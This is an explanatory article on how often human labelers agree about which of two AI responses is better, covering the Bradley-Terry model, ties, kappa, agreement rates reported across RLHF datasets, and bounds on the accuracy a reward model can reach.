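# How often people agree on which AI response is better, and how agreement depends on the quality gap

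## Preference labels, agreement and the quality gap

Companies that build language models train them partly on human judgments of which of two responses to a prompt is better. People who compare the same two responses often disagree, and how often they do depends a great deal on the responses. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives two examples from a dataset in which OpenAI collected people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. Two summaries of a post asking for advice about a road trip across the United States received 11 votes each. When people compared summaries of a post by someone dating a married man, all 22 votes went to the same one.

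The difference in agreement is plausible given the summaries. Both road-trip summaries ask whether to revisit childhood places or see new ones, and they differ mainly in length and wording. In the other pair, the losing summary has a hard-to-follow sentence about what friends "see when they look at me". The winning one states plainly that the man is separated but still lives with his wife, and that the writer's friends do not support the relationship. Gooding and Mansoor attribute much of the variation in agreement to the "quality differential", or quality gap, which is how much better one response is than the other. Luck is very unlikely to explain the unanimous vote, since 22 coin tosses would all land the same way about once in two million tries (a calculation made for this reference). Both pairs are extreme cases chosen as illustrations. Across whole datasets, two people typically agree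 on 60 to 75% of pairs.

### How labelers compare responses

A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt. A labeler, usually a contractor or crowdworker, says which is better. Labeling procedures vary a good deal, which affects what an agreement figure means.

The Reddit summaries come from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The team took summaries from successive versions of their own model, from simpler baselines and from the posts' original writers. Before seeing the post, a labeler wrote down what each summary seemed to mean. The labeler then rated, on a 9-point scale, how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. Most of the 64,832 comparisons have only one label, because the team preferred more pairs to more opinions per pair.

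In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked each labeler to rank four to nine responses at once to collect comparisons faster. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Pairs from the same ranking are not independent evidence, because a labeler who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C.

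*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Anthropic, 2022) collected preference labels from crowdworkers who talked with a model that offered two responses at every turn. The crowdworkers picked the more helpful response and continued the conversation from it. They also recorded their preference strength, meaning how much better they thought the chosen response was. The researchers discarded every comparison with the weakest preference strength and treated the rest as either-or choices of equal weight.

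The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how this kind of training stopped relying on preference pairs alone. Ouyang and colleagues' 2022 recipe had three steps, two of which depended on labelers' comparisons. Tülu 3, an openly documented 2024 recipe, used about a million preference pairs, then added training on problems whose answers a program can check. The developers of DeepSeek R1 trained it mainly on such problems and used preference labels near the end to improve its responses to general requests.

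### From choices to scores

A reward model is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single score for a response. Developers train it on labelers' choices so that its scores predict which response people will prefer, then train another language model to write responses that score highly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists practical reasons for working in two stages: developers can train the reward model by ordinary supervised learning and test it in isolation, and they can continue training the other model on prompts that no person has labeled.

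Something has to connect scores to choices, and in nearly all of this work it is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) traces the use of pairwise preferences in this field back to it. If Δ is the score of response A minus the score of response B, then

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)).

The left side is the choice probability, the chance that a randomly drawn labeler prefers A. When the scores come from a reward model, Δ is the margin. A margin of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between scores, so Ouyang and colleagues could add a constant to every score after training to make human-written responses average zero.

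For each pair, the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model currently gives to the response the labeler chose. The penalty is 0.13 if the model favors the chosen response by a margin of 2, and 2.13 if it favors the rejected response by the same margin. If 72% of labelers would prefer A, a model that gives A an enormous margin incurs a large penalty on the other 28% of labels. The average penalty is lowest at a margin of 0.94, which corresponds to a 72% probability for A.

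If the model were trained on all 22 votes for the road-trip Reddit pair, which split 11–11, the margin with the lowest loss would be zero. The unanimous Reddit pair has no such margin, because every increase lowers the loss a little further, but its margin is limited because the same model must also fit thousands of other pairs. In practice, though, the model is mostly trained on one label per pair. It has to learn that responses like the road-trip pair are close from many roughly similar pairs, some labeled one way and some the other.

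The formula also assumes that each response has one score that holds for every labeler. Under this assumption, an even vote can only mean that the two responses are equally good.

### Ties

The Bradley–Terry model allows only two outcomes, a win or a loss (*Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019). Labelers often want to answer "about the same", and some interfaces let them. For example, MultiPref, one of two datasets examined in *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), gives labelers a tie option.

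Statisticians have extended the Bradley–Terry formula to allow ties in two ways. Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed that a judge declares a tie whenever the perceived difference falls below a threshold. Davidson (1970) made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) adapts both versions to language models. Each has one extra parameter that controls how common ties are, and Chen and colleagues set it so that an evenly matched pair ties half the time. With Davidson's version at that setting and a margin of 2, a labeler picks A 53% of the time, declares a tie 39% of the time and picks B 7% of the time (calculated for this reference). When ties are excluded, A wins 88% of the time, exactly the Bradley–Terry figure. This match does not hold for Rao and Kupper's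 version.

If Davidson was right about how ties arise, a researcher can drop them without distorting the balance between A and B. Dropping them still changes the mix of pairs. Ties are most common where the quality gap is narrow, so a dataset without them holds fewer hard pairs than its labelers saw, and its agreement rate will probably be higher. Dropping ties or near-ties is common. Anthropic's researchers dropped the weakest preferences, and Chen and colleagues quote the developers of Meta's Llama 3 as saying they discarded pairs with similar responses at one stage of training.

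Whether near-tied pairs help training is less clear. Chen and colleagues found that adding them made translation and summarization worse under direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Stiennon and colleagues, who did train a reward model, found that low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still better to include than to leave out.

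### Measuring agreement

The agreement rate is the share of pairs on which two judges pick the same response. Stiennon and colleagues leave out any pair on which either judge expresses indifference, so a labeler who guesses will agree with anyone 50% of the time. This chance rate falls as the number of possible answers grows. With a tie option, a labeler who picks among the three answers at random agrees a third of the time. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labelers chose the best of four continuations of a passage, so the chance rate was 25%. The researchers' 38% agreement with them on one task was therefore above chance, though it looks low beside figures for two-way choices.

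Cohen's kappa corrects for the floor:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two judges would agree if each kept their habits, such as how often they pick the left-hand response, but ignored the pair in front of them. Say two labelers judge 100 pairs and agree on 72. If each picks the left-hand response half the time, the expected agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.22/0.50, or 0.44. Now say they still agree on 72 pairs, but each picks the left-hand response 80 times. By habit alone, they would both pick left on 64 pairs and both pick right on 4, so the expected agreement is 68%. Kappa falls to 0.04/0.32, or about 0.13. When the responses appear in random order and labelers have no favorite side, the expected agreement is 50% and kappa is twice the agreement rate minus one.

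For graded answers, such as "slightly better" and "significantly better", researchers often use a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for answers that are close. Zhang and colleagues report weighted values of 0.268 for the MultiPref dataset and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Converting these values into the percentage of pairs on which annotators agreed requires the underlying table of answers.

Labelers can agree with one another very well while all rewarding the same wrong thing. Comparing their choices with researchers' choices tests whether they apply the standard the researchers had in mind. In Anthropic's 2022 work, the researchers matched their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, which they called poor. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers closely, and on one subset of summaries labelers matched researchers 77% of the time (give or take 2 points), while researchers matched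 one another 73% of the time (give or take 4). The higher figure for labelers is a little surprising, but the error ranges overlap, and the team attributed much of the noise to the comparisons being difficult and subjective.

Agreement also depends on what labelers are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed with each other 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately.

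A labeler can also be compared with the majority label, the response that most of several labelers chose for the same pair. Individual mistakes affect a majority label less than a single label. Stiennon and colleagues found that the majority label of three labelers matched researchers 77% of the time, against 72% for a single label. But if the labeler's own vote counts toward the majority, the match rate is inflated. Three people choosing by coin toss would each match their majority 75% of the time (calculated for this reference), because at least two of the three are always in it. A 75% match with such a majority is therefore no evidence of skill, whereas 75% agreement between two separate labelers would be high.

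### Estimating the quality gap

Nobody observes the quality gap directly. Researchers estimate it from things they can record, and four such proxies come up repeatedly.

- Which systems wrote the responses. Two summaries from the same model are usually closer in quality than a summary from a weak model and one by a person. A weak system still writes the better response to some prompts, so this proxy describes the average gap across a group of pairs and can be wrong about any one of them.
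- The labeler's stated preference strength. MultiPref labelers marked their choice as slightly or significantly better, while for HelpSteer2 Zhang and colleagues infer the strength from two separate ratings on a five-point scale, counting a difference of one point as slight and anything larger as significant. Labelers use such scales differently, enough that Stiennon and colleagues worked out a separate threshold for each labeler above which they expected 80% of the labels to match their own.
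- The reward model's margin. It costs no extra labeling, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts it into a predicted vote. That prediction is only as good as the model's calibration, meaning the match between its stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and the researchers behind *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) recalibrated openly available reward models because of possible overconfidence.
- The vote split among several labelers. This is the most direct estimate of the choice probability, but 22 votes on a pair is rare, and MultiPref has four labelers per pair and HelpSteer2 three to five. With so few votes unanimity comes cheaply, since four people tossing coins will all agree one time in eight.

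Another problem with the vote split comes from assuming that each response has one score for everybody. An 11–11 split could mean that labelers saw little difference between the two road-trip summaries, or that half firmly preferred the short one and half firmly preferred the long one. Zhang and colleagues did find pairs on which labelers significantly preferred opposite responses. Telling these cases apart requires the labelers' stated preference strength as well as the vote count.

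## Agreement rates reported for preference datasets

Published agreement rates for preference datasets range from 38% to 82%, while two people typically agree 60 to 75% of the time. Much of the extra spread comes from differences in how researchers collected and counted the judgments, so the rates are hard to interpret without knowing how they were measured.

Several of the figures come from two studies published in 2023. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* presents MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. The researchers put the questions to six language models and asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare the answers. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues used language models as cheap stand-ins for human labelers and measured agreement between people to learn how inconsistent the stand-ins should be.

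| Study | What a judge chose from | Source of the responses | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019 | Best of four, no ties | Mostly several samples from one model | Two researchers: about 60%. Researcher and labeler: 38% on sentiment, 46% on summaries |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Ranking of four to nine responses | Mostly models trained on human demonstrations | Two training labelers: 72.6 ± 1.5%. Two held-out labelers: 77.3 ± 1.3% |
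| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022 | Two responses, no ties, weakest preferences dropped | One or two models in a live chat | Researcher and crowdworker: about 63% |
| *Safe RLHF*, 2023 | Pairs drawn from three to six responses, with an option to mark a pair invalid | One model | Two crowdworkers: 61.65% on one overall judgment, 69.00% on helpfulness, 66.53% on safety |
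| Dubois and colleagues, 2023 | Two responses, no ties | Two samples from one model | Held-out annotator and the majority label of three: 66% |
| *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, 2023 | Two responses or a tie | Six models of very different strength | Two labelers: 63% and 67% with ties (one figure per turn), 81% and 82% without |

All the responses behind these figures came from models from 2023 or earlier. Newer models probably produce fewer plain failures, which would leave labelers with closer pairs, but this is a guess. The table excludes the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 figures because they are weighted kappas. The MT-Bench researchers sampled 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can compare answers from two anonymous models, to test AI judges against voters. They measured agreement between people only on MT-Bench.

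### Choosing the best of four

The lowest figures come from the 2019 study, where labelers picked the best of four responses. The researchers offered four because a labeler who has already read the prompt can judge extra responses with little extra effort. They hired labelers through the data-labeling company Scale AI and gave them written instructions and about 100 of their own comparisons as examples. The labelers still picked the researchers' choice only 38% of the time when the aim was a continuation with positive sentiment. The researchers agreed with each other only about 60% of the time, which they attributed to the lack of a clear right answer, especially when the outputs were similar.

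With a chance rate of 25%, these figures look worse than they are. A rough conversion (calculated for this reference) treats each comparison as one where the judges either agree for a reason or pick at random. If they agree for a reason on a share k of comparisons, then

agreement = k + (1 − k) × chance rate.

For the two researchers, 0.60 = k + (1 − k) × 0.25, so k is about 0.47. With two responses the chance rate is 0.50, and the same k gives an agreement rate of 73%. The same conversion turns the 46% on summaries into 64% and the 38% on sentiment into 59%. These converted rates are probably a little low, because picking the best of four responses means separating the top two, which are usually closer in quality than two responses taken at random.

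The two published numbers differ by more than 12 points, but after conversion, the researchers' own agreement is about the same as the 72.6% agreement among Ouyang and colleagues' labelers.

### What happens when researchers drop ties

The MT-Bench paper shows the effect of ties most directly, because it reports agreement with and without them for the same labelers and questions. On one of the two turns, two labelers gave the same verdict in 63% of 721 comparisons when a tie counted as a verdict. Among the 479 comparisons without ties, the rate was 81%.

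The two pairs of numbers are enough to reconstruct roughly what the labelers did, assuming that the 479 are the comparisons in which neither person chose a tie. About 454 of the 721 comparisons ended in agreement, and about 388 of the 479. The difference, 66, must be comparisons in which both people chose a tie. The rest follows by subtraction (calculated for this reference):

| What the two labelers did | Comparisons | Share of 721 |
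|---|---|---|
| Picked the same response | 388 | 54% |
| Both chose a tie | 66 | 9% |
| One chose a tie, the other picked a response | 176 | 24% |
| Picked opposite responses | 91 | 13% |

Dropping ties removes 66 agreements and 176 disagreements, so the agreement rate rises even though no one's judgments changed.

Neither figure is the correct one. The 63% counts a labeler who sees a tie and one who slightly prefers A as disagreeing just as much as two who pick opposite responses. The 81% excludes the third of comparisons that at least one labeler called a tie. The two figures still differ after correcting for chance. With the researchers' chance rates of 33% and 50%, the corrected agreement is about 0.45 with ties and 0.62 without them.

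A third way to calculate agreement is to estimate the rate under a forced choice, by assuming that everyone who chose a tie had tossed a coin instead. Half of the 66 double ties and half of the 176 comparisons with a single tie would then become agreements, which gives 509 agreements out of 721, or 71%. The other turn, with 67% and 82%, also comes to about 71%. The forced-choice rate would be somewhat higher if people who choose a tie have slight leanings that others tend to share. Still, 71% is a better figure than either published one for comparison with datasets that had no tie option.

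Although the labelers' instructions included the line "Please use the tie button sparsely", by the reconstruction above each person used it on about a fifth of comparisons. With looser instructions, the gap between the two versions of the rate would probably have been wider.

Ties are the most visible way for hard pairs to leave a dataset, but several of these projects had others:

- MT-Bench labelers could skip up to five questions if they were not confident.
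- Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to skip prompts where the task was very unclear.
- The crowdworkers in *Safe RLHF* could mark a preference pair as invalid.
- Anthropic's researchers dropped the weakest preferences.

Each of these probably raises the agreement rate, but none of the studies reports a second figure that would show by how much. This makes Anthropic's 63% a little more striking, because the researchers only tried to match choices that the crowdworkers had been at least moderately sure of.

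### Who the judges are

In the clearest comparison, carefully selected labelers agreed with each other less often than unscreened ones, although careful selection ought to raise agreement. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors using a screening test for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and skill at spotting harmful responses. They also hired a separate group, from the same vendors, that took no test and produced no training data. The screened labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time and the unscreened ones 77.3%, a difference larger than the stated margins of error can explain.

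The evidence is too weak to conclude that screening lowers agreement. The screening test did not mainly select for typical tastes, and people chosen for their sensitivity to different groups might well notice more reasons to prefer either response. The two sets of labelers may also have judged different material. The held-out labelers are known to have evaluated models, and some of those comparisons were lopsided. In the main evaluation, labelers preferred the largest trained model to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. The researchers also told labelers to prioritize helpfulness when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations.

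Anthropic's 63% is the rate of agreement between researchers and crowdworkers. The researchers selected crowdworkers for how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were, expecting that people who did well on this would also judge responses well. They did not select for agreement, and they mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. About 20 crowdworkers had produced roughly 80% of the data when the researchers drew up their list of preferred workers, so the 63% may largely reflect the tastes of a few dozen people. Unlike the researchers, the crowdworkers had written the requests themselves and knew what they wanted.

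The 63% figure comes from about 320 comparisons, so sampling error alone is around 5 points either way (calculated for this reference). The researchers also suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. If the sample had unusually many hard pairs, 63% understates how often the two groups agree in general.

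Dubois and colleagues' 66%, by contrast, may overstate how often two people agree, because it compares one person with a majority label, which is usually easier to match than a single person's label. How much easier depends on how disagreement is spread over the pairs. If 74% of labelers preferred the same response on each pair, one labeler would match the majority label of three others 66% of the time but a single other labeler only 62% of the time (calculated for this reference). If labelers were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, both rates would be 66%. The rate at which two labelers agree is therefore between 62% and 66%.

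*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a more recent study outside preference labeling, found an effect of similar size. Three people sorted each text into categories, and the study compared language models' labels with theirs. The models agreed more with the label chosen by at least two of the three people than with each person's label separately. The average gain was 0.08 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure much like Cohen's kappa. For a choice between two equally common options, that would be about 4 percentage points more agreement.

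Agreement is even higher when the second judge can see the first judge's answer. In *Safe RLHF*, researchers inspected 10% of the crowdworkers' labels and approved at least 90% of those when helpfulness and safety had separate labels. Two crowdworkers labeling independently agreed only 66 to 69% of the time on the same kinds of judgment. When two responses are close, an inspector probably accepts any defensible choice, while a second labeler has to make the same choice. Both rates can therefore be accurate, but only the agreement rate is comparable with the other figures in the table.

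MT-Bench has a smaller complication of this type. When a labeler's choice differed from that of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, the interface showed GPT-4's judgment and let the labeler change their vote. Labelers were willing to do so in 34% of those cases. If the changed votes were included in the agreement figures, they would have raised the human–human rate, because both people would have been moving toward GPT-4's choices.

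### What labelers are asked to judge

*Safe RLHF* contains the best test of how the question affects agreement, because the researchers varied little else. They collected two sets of labels for the responses from their first round of training. For one set, crowdworkers gave a single overall preference. For the other, they ranked the responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, after checking each response against 14 categories of harm. Agreement was 61.65% for the overall preference, 7 points higher for helpfulness, and 5 points higher for safety.

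In the paper's example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, and the other follows the instruction in a well-organized way. Two crowdworkers could easily agree that the second is more helpful and the first is safer. If they have to name one better response, they must also weigh helpfulness against safety, and people can differ on that even when they see the responses the same way. So part of what looks like noise in an overall preference is disagreement about priorities. The effect is likely smaller for ordinary requests, where the two criteria seldom conflict.

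This test provides little evidence about detailed instructions in general. Ouyang and colleagues wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room, while Anthropic's researchers relied on the crowdworkers' intuitions. Reported agreement was about 73% with the detailed guidance and 63% without it, which is consistent with guidance helping. But the first figure is agreement among labelers and the second is agreement between crowdworkers and researchers, so we can't tell how much of the 10-point difference is due to the guidance.

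### How much of the spread comes from procedure

The reported agreement rates range from 38% to 82%, a spread of 44 points. Both extremes result from counting rules. The 38% comes from a four-way choice, and the 82% comes from a three-way choice with ties removed. Converting every figure to a forced choice between two responses narrows the range to 59% to 77%, or 18 points. The 2019 figures of 38%, 46% and 60% become about 59%, 64% and 73%, all four MT-Bench figures become about 71%, Dubois and colleagues' 66% becomes 62 to 66%, and the other figures don't change. The counting rules alone could therefore account for about 26 of the original 44 points, or close to 60% of the spread (calculated for this reference). This estimate is crude because it depends on the two most extreme figures and on the simple models behind the conversions.

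Some of the remaining 18 points also looks procedural. After conversion, the three figures in the table that compare researchers with hired labelers are 59%, 63% and 64%, while those that compare people within one group range from about 62% to 77%. This would make sense if each group understood the task differently. The pattern doesn't always hold, because the labelers whom Stiennon and colleagues closely trained agreed with researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. Leaving out the three mixed comparisons and the single overall judgment from *Safe RLHF* narrows the range to between 11 and 15 points. On that basis, procedure could explain two thirds to three quarters of the original spread, but this is an upper estimate because leaving out figures can only narrow a range.

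The quality gap could explain part of the remaining difference. The crowdworkers for *AlpacaFarm* compared two samples from the same model, which are often close in quality. MT-Bench labelers compared answers from models as far apart as GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B, whose average win rates against the other models on writing questions were 61% and 15%. The converted agreement rates were 62 to 66% for the similar responses and 71% for the mixed ones, which is consistent with wider gaps making agreement easier.

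The comparison is weak evidence for that, however. The MT-Bench labelers were mostly graduate students earning about $35 an hour, and the two projects used different prompts and labelers. Ouyang and colleagues' training labelers agreed 73% of the time on responses that came mostly from one family of models, which is at least as high as the MT-Bench rate. A dataset's overall agreement rate depends on the quality gap and everything else that varies between projects, so the gap's effect is easier to see among pairs that the same labelers judged under the same rules.

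## What theory predicts about agreement and the accuracy ceiling

The choice probability p determines how often two labelers agree on a pair. If each of them independently picks response A with probability p, both pick A with probability p² and both pick B with probability (1 − p)², so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

The Bradley–Terry model converts a score difference into p, which gives the expected agreement rate. In the table (calculated for this reference), Δ is the true score of the better response minus that of the worse one.

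| Δ | Labelers who pick the better response | Two labelers agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |

Agreement rises slowly while the quality gap is small. Going from no gap to a gap of 0.5 adds 3 points, while going from 1 to 2 adds 18. Near an even split, a small shift towards A makes two labelers more likely to both pick A but less likely to both pick B, and the two effects nearly cancel. The formula for agreement, p² + (1 − p)², equals ½ + 2(p − ½)². For small gaps p is about ½ + Δ/4, so agreement is about ½ + Δ²/8. This approximation is good at Δ = 0.5, 2 points too high at Δ = 1, and far too high at Δ = 2, where it gives 100%.

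Agreement is therefore a poor way to measure small gaps. To distinguish 53% agreement from 50% with reasonable confidence (two standard errors), a researcher needs about 1,100 pairs with two labels each. About 70 people voting on a single pair with a gap of 0.5 would show the preference just as clearly, since 62% of them would favor one response.

### From one pair to a whole dataset

A dataset's agreement rate is the average of its pairs' agreement rates. If half the pairs have Δ = 0.5 (53% expected agreement) and half have Δ = 2 (79%), the dataset's expected rate is 66%, even though no pair has an expected rate near 66%.

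The quality gap varies within real datasets, and how it varies depends on how the developers produced the responses. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, work out the case where both responses to a prompt are random samples from one model. They assume that the true scores of the model's responses follow a bell curve with variance σ², and that the chance of a labeler picking the better response is the logistic function of β times the gap. β measures the labeler's ability. Labels are random at β = 0 and approach perfect accuracy as β grows. They report that labelers pick the better response 67.5% of the time when β²σ² is 1, 72.5% when it is 2, 77.8% when it is 4 and 84.3% when it is 10.

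The paper seems to pair these percentages with the wrong values of β²σ². A recalculation for this reference reproduces them only if β²σ² is the variance of the difference between the two scores. The paper defines σ² as the variance of a single response's score, and the difference between two independent samples has twice that variance. Under that definition, the percentages correspond to β²σ² values of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. The next table uses the spread of the difference instead of σ², and adds agreement rates calculated for this reference.

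| Standard deviation of Δ | Labelers who pick the better response | Two labelers agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 67.5% | 59% |
| 1.4 | 72.5% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 77.8% | 70% |
| 3.2 | 84.3% | 78% |

The usual agreement rates of 60 to 75% correspond to a standard deviation between about 1.1 and 2.7. If the bell curve is roughly right, a typical preference dataset contains many near-ties and a moderate number of clear wins.

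Labeler ability and the spread of responses enter these sums only as a product. As Sun and colleagues point out, a developer who wants more reliable labels can therefore find better labelers or collect more varied responses. For the same reason, you can't tell from an agreement rate which of the two a dataset lacks. A later paper, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), has the same structure. It uses β for the amount of noise instead of the labeler's ability, and its performance guarantee for a limited number of labels depends on β divided by the spread of true rewards. With unlimited data, the guarantee is the same for noisy labels as for perfect ones.

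Sun and colleagues also propose comparing responses to different prompts. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, such pairs have wider quality gaps on average than pairs that share a prompt, so labelers pick the better response more often. Agreement would rise even though the labelers were no more skilled. Developers may not benefit, though, because some of the extra gap may come from one prompt being easier to answer than the other.

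### The accuracy ceiling

Suppose a predictor knows p exactly for every pair. It still can't know which response a particular labeler will choose, so its best strategy is to pick the response that most people prefer. It will match a new label with probability max(p, 1 − p), and the accuracy ceiling for a dataset is the average of max(p, 1 − p) over its pairs. For the dataset that is half Δ = 0.5 and half Δ = 2, this is the average of 62% and 88%, or 75%. The two labelers agreed 66% of the time, so the best predictor's accuracy is 9 points higher than their agreement rate.

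A perfect predictor can agree with a labeler more often than two labelers agree with each other. Only the labeler's choice is noisy in the first comparison, while in the second both choices are noisy and either person may have made the unusual one.

The agreement rate limits the ceiling from both sides. Let m be the larger of p and 1 − p for a given pair. Agreement on that pair is m² + (1 − m)². Since 1 − m is never larger than m, this is at most m² + m(1 − m), which equals m. So agreement never exceeds the ceiling. For the other side, agreement on the pair is also ½ + 2(m − ½)². An average of squares is at least as large as the square of the average, so if a dataset has agreement a and ceiling M, then a is at least ½ + 2(M − ½)². Solving for M gives

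a ≤ M ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

| Agreement | Lowest possible ceiling | Ceiling if gaps follow a bell curve | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 72% |
| 63% | 63% | 72% | 75.5% |
| 73% | 73% | 80% | 84% |
| 75% | 75% | 82% | 85% |

For a given agreement rate, the accuracy ceiling is highest when every pair is equally noisy. At 63% agreement, 75.5% of labelers would then favor the better response on every pair. The ceiling is lowest when each pair is either unanimous or a coin flip. At 63% agreement, 26% of pairs would then be unanimous and 74% would be coin flips, on which even a perfect predictor would be right only half the time.

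Neither extreme is realistic, and the bell-curve figures (calculated for this reference from Sun and colleagues' set-up) are in the upper half of the range. A dataset that mixes obvious failures with near-identical responses would fall lower. Knowing only the agreement rate leaves 10 to 13 points of uncertainty about the ceiling, so the distribution of quality gaps matters a good deal.

These bounds are much older than preference labeling. Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, studied a rule that classifies a new item by copying the label of the most similar item already labeled. With enough data the most similar item is practically identical to the new one, so the rule in effect predicts one labeler's answer from another's. In the limit, its error rate is the rate at which two labelers disagree. If R* is the best possible error rate, the rule's error lies between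 R* and 2R*(1 − R*). Replacing the rule's error with 1 − a and R* with 1 − M gives exactly the bounds above. Cover and Hart needed some conditions on the data, but Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, gives two proofs that hold for every distribution. A simpler bound follows, which is that two labelers disagree at most twice as often as the best predictor errs. If they disagree on 37% of pairs, the simpler bound implies that every predictor errs on at least 18.5%, and the exact bound raises this to 24.5%.

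### The belief that agreement is the ceiling

By the calculations above, the ceiling on a model's accuracy is at least as high as the agreement rate. Many researchers instead treat the agreement rate itself as the ceiling. For example, the main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) is that agreement between labelers approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance.

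Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to test whether agreement between labelers limits how well a model can perform. In the simplest simulation, two artificial labelers sorted items into two classes. Each item had a number drawn from a standard normal distribution, and each labeler chose a class at random with a probability given by the logistic function of that number. The researchers trained a model on 1,000 items, half labeled by each labeler, and tested it on 100 new items that both had labeled. Over 100 repetitions, the model reached a Cohen's kappa of about 0.35 with the labelers, compared with 0.16 between the labelers themselves.

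This simulation happens to match the first row of the bell-curve table, where the standard deviation of Δ is 1. For that row, the theory predicts 59% agreement and a 67.5% accuracy ceiling, which convert to kappas of 0.17 and 0.35 (calculated for this reference). The trained model, with twice the labelers' kappa, was therefore about as good as any model could be.

Richie and colleagues then gave the two simulated labelers different thresholds, varied how consistent their choices were, and hid from the model a variable that the labelers used. The model still beat the labelers' agreement in a broad range of cases. It fell short when the hidden variable mattered enough, which is probably why real models have so often scored below human agreement and made the belief look true. Simulations only show what can happen, but the paper also cites earlier work that found 20 real systems, across six papers,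 that outperformed human agreement.

Developers who stop improving a model once its accuracy matches the human agreement rate may miss several points of achievable accuracy, and may pay for a new dataset when the model could still learn from the old one.

Accuracy against labels also differs from accuracy about which response is better. A reward model that always ranked the better response higher would score only 75% against single labels in the half-and-half dataset. The ceiling limits the score researchers can observe, and a model can reach it only by learning the true order.

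### What majority labels add

If each labeler picks A with probability p, a majority of three picks A with probability

q = p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

The majority label then matches a fresh fourth labeler with probability qp + (1 − q)(1 − p).

If a dataset has 72% agreement and all its pairs are equally noisy, 83% of labelers favor the better response on each pair, and the majority of three labelers picks it 92% of the time. That majority matches a new labeler 78% of the time, 6 points more than a single label does. If instead 44% of the pairs are unanimous and the rest are coin flips, the majority matches a new labeler 72% of the time, the same as a single label, because its choice is still a coin flip on the pairs where labelers disagree. If the quality gaps follow a bell curve, the majority matches a new labeler about 75.5% of the time (all calculated for this reference).

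Comparing the two rates is therefore a simple test of what kind of disagreement a dataset contains. The 5-point gain that Stiennon and colleagues saw with majorities of three, from 72% to 77%, fits a bell curve or fairly even noise much better than a mixture of unanimous pairs and coin flips. This evidence is only suggestive, since they compared labelers with researchers, who come from a different pool.

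As the number of voters grows, their majority matches a fresh labeler more often, approaching the accuracy ceiling. For equally noisy pairs with a ceiling of 83%, the match rises from 72% with one vote to 78% with three and 81% with five. The majority is itself a predictor, so its match with a labeler outside the vote can't exceed the ceiling. A researcher with four labels per pair can measure a lower bound on the ceiling by comparing the majority of three votes with the fourth, and calculate an upper bound from pairwise agreement. In the equally noisy case these bounds would be 78% and 83%, a narrower range than agreement alone provides.

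Testing a reward model against majority labels also changes what its accuracy means. In the equally noisy dataset, a perfect predictor would match 83% of single labels but 92% of majority labels, so a score of 80% would be 3 points below the limit for single labels and 12 points below it for majority labels.

### Published estimates of the best possible error

Researchers in other fields have tried to estimate the accuracy ceiling directly. In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) start from the fact that the lowest possible error rate on a two-way choice is the average of min(p, 1 − p), where p is the probability that an item's label is the first of the two options. If someone supplies p for each item, a researcher can compute this average without training a model or looking at the items.

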